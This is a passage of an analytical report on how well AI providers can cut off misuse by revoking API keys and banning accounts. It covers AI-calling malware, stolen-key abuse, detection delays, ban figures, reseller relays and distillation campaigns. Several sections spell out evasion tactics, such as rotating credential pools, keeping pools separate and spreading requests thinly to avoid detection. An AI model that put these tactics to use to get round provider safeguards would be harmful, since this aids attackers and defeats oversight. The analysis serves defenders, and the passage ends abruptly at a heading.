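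The first known real attack using such malware came in June 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. The malware posed as an image generator while it obtained commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The commands gathered information about the victim's computer and copied its documents for the attackers.

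PROMPTSTEAL needed the model to generate commands every time it ran, but APT28 could have stolen documents without it. Malware authors routinely write such commands themselves, and the group could have put them directly into the program. Cancelling the malware's access to the model would have broken the copies in use and forced a fairly simple rewrite. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the malware probably used stolen tokens, whereas Fishbein notes that analysts had seen no built-in key. Neither reports that a revocation stopped the campaign, and Google saw new versions with a different command-and-control method.

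PROMPTFLUX, which Google also found in June 2025, used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was designed to do this every hour. The malware was unfinished and could not yet break into a device or network. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

Every rewritten copy of PROMPTFLUX would have carried the same API key, so cancelling that key would have stopped all of them from changing. The copies would have stayed on the infected computers, but antivirus companies would again have had unchanging code to detect. The malware's author had prepared for the problem that ended MalTerminal by making PROMPTFLUX request whichever release of the Gemini model was current, so Google could retire an old release without breaking the malware.

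The SesameOp malware used OpenAI's service to relay commands and results, without using its AI models. Microsoft found it in July 2025 while investigating intruders who had been inside a network for several months, apparently to spy. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) explains that the operators left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, through an interface meant for building AI assistants. The malware collected the commands, carried them out and left the results in the same place. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled an API key and an account that the operators had probably used.

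This is the clearest success for revocation among the known cases, because the malware needed the account to receive commands. But the operators lost only a place to leave messages, which many other online services could provide. The cancellation also did not remove the malicious programs they had installed on the victim's network.

In 2026 malware authors began to plan for losing their API keys. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that gives attackers control of a phone, sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini's answer determines where the program taps or swipes. The security company ESET, which first identified the program, saw it use this ability to stay in the phone's list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the operators can send new Gemini keys to infected phones through the command-and-control channel, without reinstalling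 the program.

Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in the Google Play store. But cancelling its API key might stop its AI features only until the operators send another through the command-and-control (C2) channel. To make the revocation last, defenders would also have to cut that channel, which poses the same difficulties as a botnet takedown. Even without Gemini, PROMPTSPY can replay a victim's stolen PIN and block the "Uninstall" button with an invisible layer.

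Researchers described three more cases in September 2026. The most dependent on AI was CLOSEDQUORUM, found by Cisco's security research group, Talos. According to Fetterman's *The Closed Quorum* (2026), it queries up to four hosted models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and takes whichever action most of them choose. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets without further orders from a human or a command-and-control server of its own. Cancelling all its keys would therefore leave it with nothing to direct it, but companies in China, France and the United States would each have to act, and the malware appears able to run with fewer than four models. Talos could not confirm that anyone had used it in an attack, and the publicly distributed copy contained only placeholder keys.

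The other two need AI less, or at least keep other means of control. The x47.c botnet uses Grok, a model from the US company xAI, to choose among predefined actions that keep the malware installed (Arghire, 2026, *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*). The security company Qrator found it on sale with password theft and a proxy service among its features (Mascellino, 2026, *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods*). Neither feature obviously needs Grok. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet built around an AI agent that its operators control through the messaging service Telegram, which they would still have if they lost the model.

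NIK C2, which Talos described in October 2026, goes furthest in avoiding a fixed key. It is a set of tools that lets an operator control infected Windows computers, steal data and have an OpenAI model analyse it immediately. The request is sent from the victim's machine. If the operator supplies no key, NIK C2 looks for an OpenAI key on that machine and uses it. Mascellino (2026) points out in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* that OpenAI would then bill the victim and see only the victim's key in its logs.

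Talos saw a running NIK C2 server and at least three versions of the malware. In *NIK C2*, Raghuprasad (2026) judges with moderate confidence that the malware is fully functional, and argues that its built-in AI removes the delay between stealing data and exploiting it. If so, revoking API access would give defenders some of that time back. It would not stop the theft, because the malware has more than 52 commands for stealing passwords, recording keystrokes, controlling the computer and other tasks.

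| Malware | Credential | Known use in attacks | What remains without the hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Built-in key | None | Very little |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Probably stolen tokens, though analysts disagree | Yes, in Ukraine | Little, until its operators write the commands themselves |
| PROMPTFLUX | Built-in key | None | The existing copies, which stop changing |
| SesameOp | Built-in key | Yes, for spying | Other malicious programs in the network |
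| PROMPTSPY | Built-in key that operators can replace remotely | Unclear | Remote control and theft of PINs |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Keys for up to four providers | None confirmed | Very little, if every provider acts |
| NIK C2 | The operator's key or the victim's | Active server found | Theft, surveillance and screen locking |

The cases suggest that malware is shifting from fixed keys to replaceable ones, but there are few cases and the shift is uneven. CLOSEDQUORUM is recent but still has its keys built in. QUIETVAULT, which Google reported in 2025, already used AI tools on victims' computers to search for passwords and other secrets.

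Revocation is much harder when malware uses API keys it finds on its victims' computers. If NIK C2 found 50 OpenAI keys this way, OpenAI would have to cancel all of them to cut it off, and every one would belong to a customer who had done nothing wrong. The operator would need only one working key to keep using the model, and could always supply another.

### How a hosted model differs from a C2 server

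Fetterman treats the hosted models in CLOSEDQUORUM as its command-and-control (C2) infrastructure. The comparison is useful, but a provider has powers that botnet defenders lack, and malware usually depends less on a model than on a C2 server.

| Question | C2 server | Hosted model | Compared with C2, this helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The criminals, often on rented machines | The provider | The provider |
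| Does cutting it off need a court order? | Often | No | The provider |
| Who can read the traffic? | Usually only the criminals | The company that runs the model | The provider |
| What can infected computers do without it? | Little that is new | Often most of what they did before | The misuser |
| Who else uses it? | Usually nobody with a lawful purpose | Many lawful customers | The misuser |
| How many equivalents exist? | Any server the criminals can rent | Many for simple tasks, few for the hardest | Depends on the task |

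Because a provider owns the service, it can act quickly once it knows which credential to cancel. OpenAI, for example, could disable the SesameOp account under its own rules.

The provider's ability to read the traffic may be even more useful than its ability to cancel accounts. Malware can encrypt its messages to a command-and-control (C2) server, but it must send requests to a model in readable form. In 2025 an Iranian state-backed group called TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the group's C2 server address and encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that this information helped it disrupt the group's wider campaign.

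This advantage has limits. SesameOp's operators could encrypt everything because they did not need a model to process it. When a cloud company runs the model, as AWS does with Bedrock, the model's developer may never see the requests. A provider that cancels a credential immediately also can no longer see what the misuser does next. It may sometimes learn more by waiting, but the misuse continues in the meantime.

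Cutting off a botnet's C2 channels restricts infected computers more than revoking API access does. A computer that loses every C2 channel can keep following old commands but cannot receive new ones. Most malware that calls a hosted model also has an ordinary C2 channel, so it can still receive commands after losing API access. NIK C2's channel is particularly robust because it has two levels of backup for finding a server, so its operator can lose access to OpenAI and still control every infected computer.

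Malware that uses a hosted model is also harder to stop because lawful customers use the same service. A company can usually block a known command-and-control (C2) server without disrupting its own work, but blocking OpenAI would cut off employees who use it legitimately. The provider, in turn, has to find the misused credential among those of its lawful customers. This is harder still when NIK C2 sends a request from a customer's computer with that customer's own key.

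How easily a criminal can replace a revoked model depends on what the model has to do. Far fewer companies offer the most capable models than rent out servers that could be used for C2, so losing access to one of those models should, in principle, be more disruptive than losing a server. But PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight model that any host can run, and x47.c uses Grok only to choose from a short list. Many other models can do jobs this simple.

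### Work that outlasts the model's help

CLOSEDQUORUM needs an answer from hosted models before each new action. Fetterman argues that malware of this kind lets criminals hand over a whole phase of an attack, which can then continue while they sleep. The more work they hand over, the more they stand to lose when a provider cuts them off. Revocation could therefore become more powerful as malware becomes more autonomous, unless criminals switch to models that run on the infected computer.

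So far, though, criminals mostly use AI for purposes other than running malware that depends on a hosted model. Like other users, they most often use it for research and troubleshooting, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Once they have an answer or a finished program, they can use it without the model, so revoking their access does not take it away.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for them on computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. It found only 12, and seven of those were versions of FunkSec, a strain of ransomware that researchers believe was partly written by AI. FunkSec's developer built all seven within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 describes none of the 12 as calling a model while running. Cancelling the developer's AI account in February would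 have had no effect on the seven versions already built.

Unit 42 concludes that most AI-enabled malware consists of demonstrations and tests that never reach a real victim. Its figures probably understate the current problem, because its data from customers' computers ended in June 2025, before researchers had reported most of the malware families described here. The figures also exclude attacks that Palo Alto Networks' products missed, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting that those products blocked everything. The study is still a useful check on counts of files on VirusTotal, where researchers' experiments look much like criminals' malware.

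State-backed groups also use AI to prepare malware in advance. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which hackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations, contain large amounts of harmless AI-written code that disguises what they do. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, apparently only to look like ordinary software. Neither program needs a model for this once the code is written.

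The consequences can be more serious when a model is used to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Google found that criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for a widely used administration tool, based on a flaw that the tool's maker did not know about. The exploit let an attacker who already had a password get past the second login check. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, but does not believe the model was Gemini. Google told the tool's maker, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. Revoking API access would have been little use here because Google did not identify the model and the criminals already had the exploit.

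Many projects fall between these extremes. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploits for them. Cutting the group off halfway through would leave it with half the results. Likewise, FunkSec's developer could keep using the seven existing versions after losing access. If antivirus companies learned to block all seven, the developer would have to write the eighth without the model's help. Revocation can therefore slow malware development even when it cannot disable a finished program.

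For a job that needs the model only once, the timing of revocation matters most. If an exploit takes three days to write, closing the account on the second day may prevent it, but doing so on the fourth day can only make the next one harder to produce.

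## How soon misuse is noticed and cut off

The second premise is that the provider notices misuse in time and cuts it off. The delay is the time it takes to notice the misuse, work out which credential is being used, and close any other access the misuser gained along with it. Cancelling the key itself is usually quick. Public reports rarely give separate times for each step, but they describe overall delays ranging from hours to months.

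### Three weeks and eight hours

In March 2026 an intruder stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR (2026) explains that one of its researchers had put the key on a personal rented server that ran AI agents. A fault in an app on the server silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days.

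METR gives three reasons for not noticing the misuse. First, its tests use large volumes of model output, and its staff were used to odd error messages, many of them spurious. Second, not all staff could see on the usage dashboard when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding a rate limit. Third, the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill drew attention to the usage, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

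METR discovered the misuse itself and then told the developer. The thief's requests may have looked to the developer like more of METR's usual heavy use.

Other thefts have been much faster. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers incidents in which criminals used stolen access to run AI models at the owner's expense. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated several that year. Markovic's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that in the most extreme one, a thief who supplied keys to a reseller made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The victim's charges came to nearly $1 million.

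One thief made 500,000 calls at about 17 a second, which came to about $125,000 an hour. METR's thief averaged about $1,200 an hour, roughly a hundredth as much. The faster thief had access for far less time but still used more of the models. If a typical misuser makes 1,000 calls a day, the faster thief's calls equal 500 days of typical misuse. Because programs can send many requests at once, a provider that cuts off a stolen key within a day may still be too late.

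Bills often arrive too late to help catch misuse early. Unit 42 says many providers don't limit how much an account can use, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and bill customers at the end of a billing period. It has handled cases in which criminals started using an exposed key within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Neither Unit 42 nor Google names the victims, so some of their cases may be the same.

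A spending limit can cut off a stolen API key before anyone notices the theft. In February 2026, a small development company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services was billed $82,314 after roughly two days of misuse, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). A hard limit of $500 a month would have ended the misuse after less than 1% of that spending. A spending limit would not have helped METR, because heavy users need high limits, and it would not stop someone whose misuse requires only a few cheap answers.

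Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several of Google's cases the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had never used. These victims had no earlier AI spending to compare with. Any activity should have been suspicious, but nobody had a reason to look for it. Google recommends treating every unauthorised activation as a critical security incident.

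The provider sometimes notices misuse first. Between 24 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive account to get into test workspaces at Comet, which makes a tool for checking AI applications, and obtained 29 keys. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) says that an AI provider alerted Comet to unusual activity. This is closer to what the second premise requires, since the provider did not have to wait for the customer to complain.

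### Finding the credential and closing the rest

A company may notice that a credential has leaked and still not revoke it. In May 2026 LiteLLM, whose open-source software passes developers' requests to many AI models, accidentally published a file containing a master key to one of its internal tools. The company spotted the mistake and removed the file but did not revoke the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that an attacker used it in October to take control of all LiteLLM's code repositories.

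On 21 October the attacker released a version of LiteLLM that stole users' credentials. It was available for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly.

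The LiteLLM case shows how an unrevoked credential can lead to the theft of many others, although the exposed key did not give access to a hosted model. LiteLLM had about five months to cancel the key, after which its users had a few hours to replace every password and key that an affected computer could reach.

Establishing what had happened also took time. On the evening of the attack, LiteLLM believed it had identified the sequence of events, but it later found parts of that account inaccurate or incomplete and published a corrected one on 23 October (LiteLLM, 2026). A company that revokes only the credentials it suspects on the first day may leave the important one working.

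METR's search was easier because only one of its API keys had been stolen. Once it realised the extra use did not come from an evaluation, it traced the key to the researcher's server. But the intruder had also set up lasting access to that server, so if METR had only replaced the key, the intruder could have stolen the new one. METR stopped the server, revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop.

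The problem is worse when a thief controls an administrator's account. Unit 42 warns that such a thief can create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off the alerts that would reveal the misuse. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting accounts inside a victim's cloud service while watching the charges rise. An account might have been gone by the time an investigator identified it, and cancelling it would not have stopped the attacker unless the victim also removed the attacker's ability to create more.

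Changing the password may not be enough either. Markovic describes a group that tricked people into handing over active access tokens, which let it bypass both passwords and the second login check. The victim or the service provider also has to cancel the tokens.

Credentials that expire automatically cap this delay. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived tokens, and METR has shortened the life of its own credentials. A stolen token that expired after an hour could not have been used for three weeks. But short-lived tokens don't protect the owner if the thief can collect the next one, as METR's intruder might have done from the compromised server.

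### What a provider can see

A provider that runs a model on its own service can find signs of misuse mainly in what people ask the model, how much they use it, and how they pay. Requests may reveal an attempt to write ransomware. A sudden rise in use may point to a stolen API key, and new accounts that share a payment card may belong to one person.

Each kind of evidence works best against a different kind of misuse. A reseller's customers may ask for ordinary programming help, so only the volume of requests or the payments look suspicious. An attacker who needs one exploit may use the API less than a student does in an afternoon, so the main clue is the content of the requests.

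A provider can lose some of this evidence in several ways:

- Another company may run the model, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock, and keep the requests to itself.
- Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider generally does not store their requests and answers. It can still check a request automatically as it arrives, but investigators may later have no conversation to examine.
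- A thief's requests arrive under the victim's name, and with NIK C2 they can even come from the victim's computer. If a company makes 100,000 requests a day and a thief adds 1,000, the total rises by only 1%.

Providers depend partly on others to detect misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining automatic detection with reports from users. Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as evidence from Gemini. OpenAI learned of the SesameOp account from Microsoft.

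Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed public study of misusers whom a provider caught. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

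The median account had used Claude for 16 different techniques, so it seems that Anthropic often did not stop these users at their first harmful request. The number is a poor guide to how many days each account lasted, because a user could get through 16 techniques in a single long session. It may also be higher than for banned accounts in general, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

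Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, which can still be used after a ban if it is already finished. Only 54 had used Claude to move between computers inside a network. This happens later in an attack, when losing access to the model would be more disruptive. These 54 accounts had above-average risk scores.

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score for a spying campaign in which Claude carried out much of the work. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that linked the stages of an attack. The number and type of techniques did not set the most dangerous account holders apart. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. By the time Anthropic disrupted the campaign, the group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

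Anthropic has since changed its detection systems to look for this kind of automated attack. It has also added safeguards to its most capable models that immediately block some requests, including attempts to develop ransomware. A successful block removes the delay between a request and its detection, and the provider does not need to know who is behind the account. These safeguards may also block legitimate security work, so Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets defenders continue with some requests that an attacker might also make.

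### Faster bans and more mistakes

A provider could shorten the delay by banning people on weaker evidence, but because misusers are rare, it could end up banning mostly innocent customers. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are misusing its model, and an automatic check catches 95% of them but also flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 950 misusers and 4,995 innocent customers. If the provider immediately banned everyone flagged, about five in six bans would be wrong.

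If the provider waited for a second, independent check with the same error rates, it would wrongly ban only about 25 customers and still catch about 902 misusers. In practice the two checks would not be fully independent, because a security researcher's work might set off both. But the example shows why providers often wait before banning a customer.

Some of the delay is deliberate. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage rules among the reasons for a ban. OpenAI's usual seven-day warning protects a customer whose own user caused the problem, but it also gives a customer who is misusing the model another week of access.

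Anthropic publishes figures on its bans and on how often it reverses them. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
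| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have started to ban people on weaker evidence, but other explanations are possible, such as more generous decisions on appeals. Most of these bans probably had nothing to do with cyberattacks, since the total includes people who broke the company's terms of service or regional rules.

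The 42,000 successful appeals also give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. They equal 0.4% of all bans in the period, but many people who lose an account unfairly will open another or switch companies instead of appealing. If the appeals were a fair sample of all bans, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken, which is probably much too high because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

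Some customers complain that they cannot find out what they did wrong. In a forum thread called *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, one business said that its whole company had lost access and that its administrators could no longer view usage or billing. It wondered whether questions about fertiliser had caused the ban and said that Anthropic had not replied. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it resembles the case of Belo. Losing access to usage records would also make it harder for the victim of a stolen key to work out what the thief did.

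In May 2026, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to advanced AI models. METR turned off nearly all its public services, and its own staff's access to sensitive data, while it investigated, and found no sign that the attackers had reached any non-public data. It could shut down first and investigate afterwards because most of the disruption fell on METR itself. A provider that cut off a large customer before investigating might interrupt the work of thousands of people.

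### Misuse that nobody finds

These cases include only misuse that somebody eventually noticed. Suppose ten people misuse a model, and the provider catches five of them within a day and never finds the others. The known cases would have an average delay of less than a day, even though half the misuse was still going on.

The known thefts are also unusually expensive. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. Losses of that size lead companies to call in investigators, who write reports. A spy who uses a stolen key to translate a few documents each week might add only a few dollars to the owner's bill. Even METR, which works on AI risk and has its own security monitoring, missed $600,000 of use for weeks when there was no bill.

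Better detection can also make misuse seem to grow. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They think more users were asking for help with live attacks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their risk scores are based on activity in Claude's chat service, its coding tool and Anthropic's own API, so people who misused Claude through Bedrock are probably missing from the study.

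## How revoked users return, and how much access they keep

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind an online platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. One request asked for help with a grant application for experiments that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic also worked with other companies to take down the relays that disguised the origin of the platform's traffic, and warned governments and other AI developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operator had access again within days. Within weeks the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the virologists were still reaching Claude through business partners with zero data retention.

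The third premise, that a revoked user cannot soon return, failed in this case even though the revocation was unusually thorough. But Anthropic's cases don't show how common re-entry is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, and someone who gives up after one ban leaves nothing to report. Its totals of banned accounts don't show this either, because one person may have opened hundreds of them.

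### Where new access comes from

Thieves try to use a key published by mistake almost at once. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro posted working Amazon cloud keys on code- and text-sharing sites. On average, the first stranger tried a key 17 minutes after Entro posted it, and the fastest took nine minutes. Automated programs made most of the attempts. Strangers then tried hundreds of times to run AI models, though Entro had restricted the keys to block these requests. Unit 42 has handled real thefts in which criminals added a stolen key to a reseller's pool within minutes.

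Some thieves have a steady supply of stolen API keys. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them automatically. Another group infected people's computers with a program that kept collecting AI credentials. If a victim noticed the theft and replaced the key, the program sent the thieves the new one.

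Misusers can also open accounts of their own. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that one hacking group linked to China had tried to automate opening premium accounts and immediately cancelling them, and that another pooled accounts from several AI companies. Free trials make this cheaper. Okta, which sells login systems, examined a reseller that had built its pool using the $100 in free credit Amazon offered new cloud customers. The reseller charged 5–15% of the official price and had 881 users in July 2026.

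Much of the software for reusing free access is public. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub and found 513 projects that turn free access to a chatbot or coding tool into an API for other programs. Of these projects, 93% dated from 2026. They had 1,588 routes to 64 AI services, and 304 routes (19.1%) could select or rotate accounts. People usually rotate accounts to use several free allowances at once, but rotation also makes losing any one account matter less. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could find, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved.

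These figures count software, not people. Interest is also very uneven, since ten projects received 89% of the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The 93% may make the practice look newer than it is, because older projects that stopped working may have disappeared before the search.

Someone who has lost an account can buy access openly from resellers, without stealing or registering anything. Okta puts the usual discount at 70–90%. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) lists resellers offering discounts of up to 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. A reseller that paid full price for its own access could not make money at these prices, which is why Unit 42 thinks many resellers use stolen credentials.

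The market is also spread across many hosting companies. The security company Team Cymru scanned the internet for servers that relay requests from users in China to US models. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days and later more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Disconnecting the largest host would leave about 89% of these relays running, whereas disconnecting McColo cut off several botnets at once.

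Many of these servers may be small. In one cluster, just over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay. Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it does not know how many came from misusers and how many from programmers who wanted a cheaper coding assistant.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest known cases of re-entry involve AI companies trying to copy a competitor's model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. Successful distillation can give people who misuse AI a better open-weight model to switch to.

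Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies bought access from resellers that spread their requests across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

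DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax continued to get access after they were publicly exposed. DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days that July, about 80 times the total reported for it in February. Moonshot made more than 23 million between May and July. MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and apparently existed to collect conversations for training.

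Alibaba's campaign was larger than all of these, at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. It had two main pools of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
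| Zhipu | Ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

The last column helps to explain why large pools are hard to find. At least among ordinary chat users, an account that sends 860 requests a day stands out in a way that one sending six does not. Moonshot was forwarding its customers' questions to Claude and showing them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model, so the content of the requests would also have looked like normal use. Spreading requests thinly requires more accounts, but each one is likely to last longer.

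These figures come from Anthropic, which is describing its competitors and also uses the figures to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges in its own records, so those numbers are probably right. Attributing them to a particular company takes more judgement. Anthropic says that it matched technical details of the requests to staff at Moonshot and DeepSeek, and that other companies confirmed some of the attributions. Part of the growth since February may reflect better detection.

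Revoking access cannot stop a company from training on Claude's answers if it buys them from resellers, because the buyer doesn't need an account that could be banned. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them, and Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had included purchased conversations in its training data.

### A model of interrupted access

How much access a banned user keeps depends on how long each credential lasts and how quickly the user gets another. Public reports contain too few figures to measure this, but a simple model shows how the two quantities together determine access. The numbers below are only illustrative.

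Suppose that a misuser has one credential at a time, with a lifetime L and a replacement time R. Over many rounds, the misuser has access for this share of the time:

L / (L + R)

If a key lasts 8 hours, about as long as in the most extreme theft Google investigated, and takes 30 minutes to replace, the user has access 94% of the time (8/8.5).

| Lifetime (L) | Replacement time (R) | Share of time with access |
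|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks, as at METR | 30 minutes | 99.9% |
| 3 weeks | 3 days | 87.5% |
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 3 days | 10% |

The share of time a user keeps access depends only on the ratio of L, how long a key lasts before it is revoked, to R, how long it takes to replace. If L is 8 hours and R is 30 minutes, a provider can cut the share to 50% either by revoking keys 16 times faster or by making them take 16 times as long to replace. To reach 10% through faster revocation alone, it would have to revoke each key after little more than three minutes. Few human investigators could work that fast, so the provider would have to rely on automatic bans, some of which would be mistaken.

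Revoked users who are slow to replace their accounts can still keep most of their access if the provider is also slow to detect misuse. The operator of the virologists' platform took days to return. If each return took three days and each new set of accounts lasted three weeks, the operator would still have access 87.5% of the time.

The share of time also matters more for some jobs than others. Someone collecting training data can stop for a day and continue where they left off. An intruder using a model to move through a company's network may lose the opportunity if the model is unavailable for an hour.

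### Pools of credentials

Serious misusers rarely depend on one credential. If a misuser has three credentials that each work half the time and fail independently, all three are down at once only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so at least one works the other 87.5%. With seven credentials, all of them are down less than 1% of the time. A pool of credentials is therefore very effective for anyone who needs only a few answers.

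A pool of accounts helps a distiller less, because a distiller needs the combined output of thousands of them. If each account works half the time, only half the pool works on average, so the distiller has to keep twice as many accounts as it needs working at once and replace the ones it loses.

The number of new accounts an operator needs each day equals the size of the pool divided by the average life of an account in days. To keep 20,000 accounts that last 30 days each, an operator needs about 667 new ones a day. If the provider cuts the average life to one day, the operator needs 20,000 a day. If the operator can still get only 667 a day, the pool shrinks to 667 accounts. The operator loses about 97% of its capacity but never loses access completely.

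Whether an operator can afford the extra accounts depends on their price. If each cost $5, the daily bill would rise from about $3,300 to $100,000. A large company could easily pay that if each account handled 860 exchanges before it was a day old, as Alibaba's did at their busiest, because the accounts would add only about 0.6 cents to the cost of each exchange. If the provider banned each account within an hour, the extra cost would be about 14 cents per exchange, or $140,000 for every million.

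### Banning linked accounts together

The 12.5% figure depends on the three credentials failing independently. If they share a payment card, and the provider uses it to find and close all of them at once, they behave like a single credential. The misuser then has no access 50% of the time instead of 12.5%, even though each account lasts as long as before. Closing every channel of Rustock and GameOver Zeus had a similar effect.

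When Anthropic finds accounts that belong to a reseller's network, it tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole group. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, which helped to connect them.

Anthropic found and revoked only one of Alibaba's two pools of accounts. In terms of keeping access, Alibaba's thousands of accounts amounted to two credentials, one for each pool. If each pool were unavailable half the time and Anthropic never linked them, Alibaba would lose all access 25% of the time. An operator therefore gains more from keeping a few pools separate than from adding accounts to one pool.

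But separation is hard when companies buy access from the same few suppliers. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so banning one network could disrupt three campaigns. Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays that Team Cymru confirmed ran one of two related programs, which presumably made them easier to recognise. Operators could change the software, but doing so on thousands of servers would take some effort.

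Links to earlier bans can also expose a new account. Anthropic traced the operator of one reseller account to equipment that a banned group had used. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Closing the account cut off all the customers at once, but one had already used it to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

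Mistakenly linking accounts is more harmful than mistakenly banning one. Students at one university may share an internet address, and employees of one company may share a payment card, so one error could cut off as many people as the ban on Belo did.

### What resellers deliver

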